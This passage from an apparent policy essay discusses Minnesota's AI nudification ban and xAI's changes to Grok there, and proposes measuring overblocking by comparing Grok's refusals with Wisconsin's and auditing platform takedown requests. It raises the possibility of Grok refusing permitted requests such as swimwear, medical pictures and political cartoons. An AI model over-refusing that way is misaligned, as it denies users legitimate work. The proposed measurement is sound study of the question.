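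Minnesota's ban was in force for two months, and xAI changed Grok in the state, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Researchers with access to the company's records could test for overblocking by comparing the requests that Grok refused there with those it refused in neighbouring Wisconsin. If most of the extra refusals were for sexual images of people who had not consented, the fear of overblocking would look exaggerated. If most were for swimwear, medical pictures and cartoons of governors, xAI would have a strong point, although it chose how cautiously to comply.

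Platforms should publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject and how many posts they later restore. Independent reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of the removed posts under strict confidentiality, because a platform that deletes everything will report no disputes. In a sample of 2,000, a false-request rate of 1 per cent would mean about 20 bad removals, and a rate like the one in the copyright study would mean nearly 600. Reviewers should separately count requests made on behalf of politicians, since a few successful attempts to remove satire could damage public debate more than hundreds of honest mistakes.
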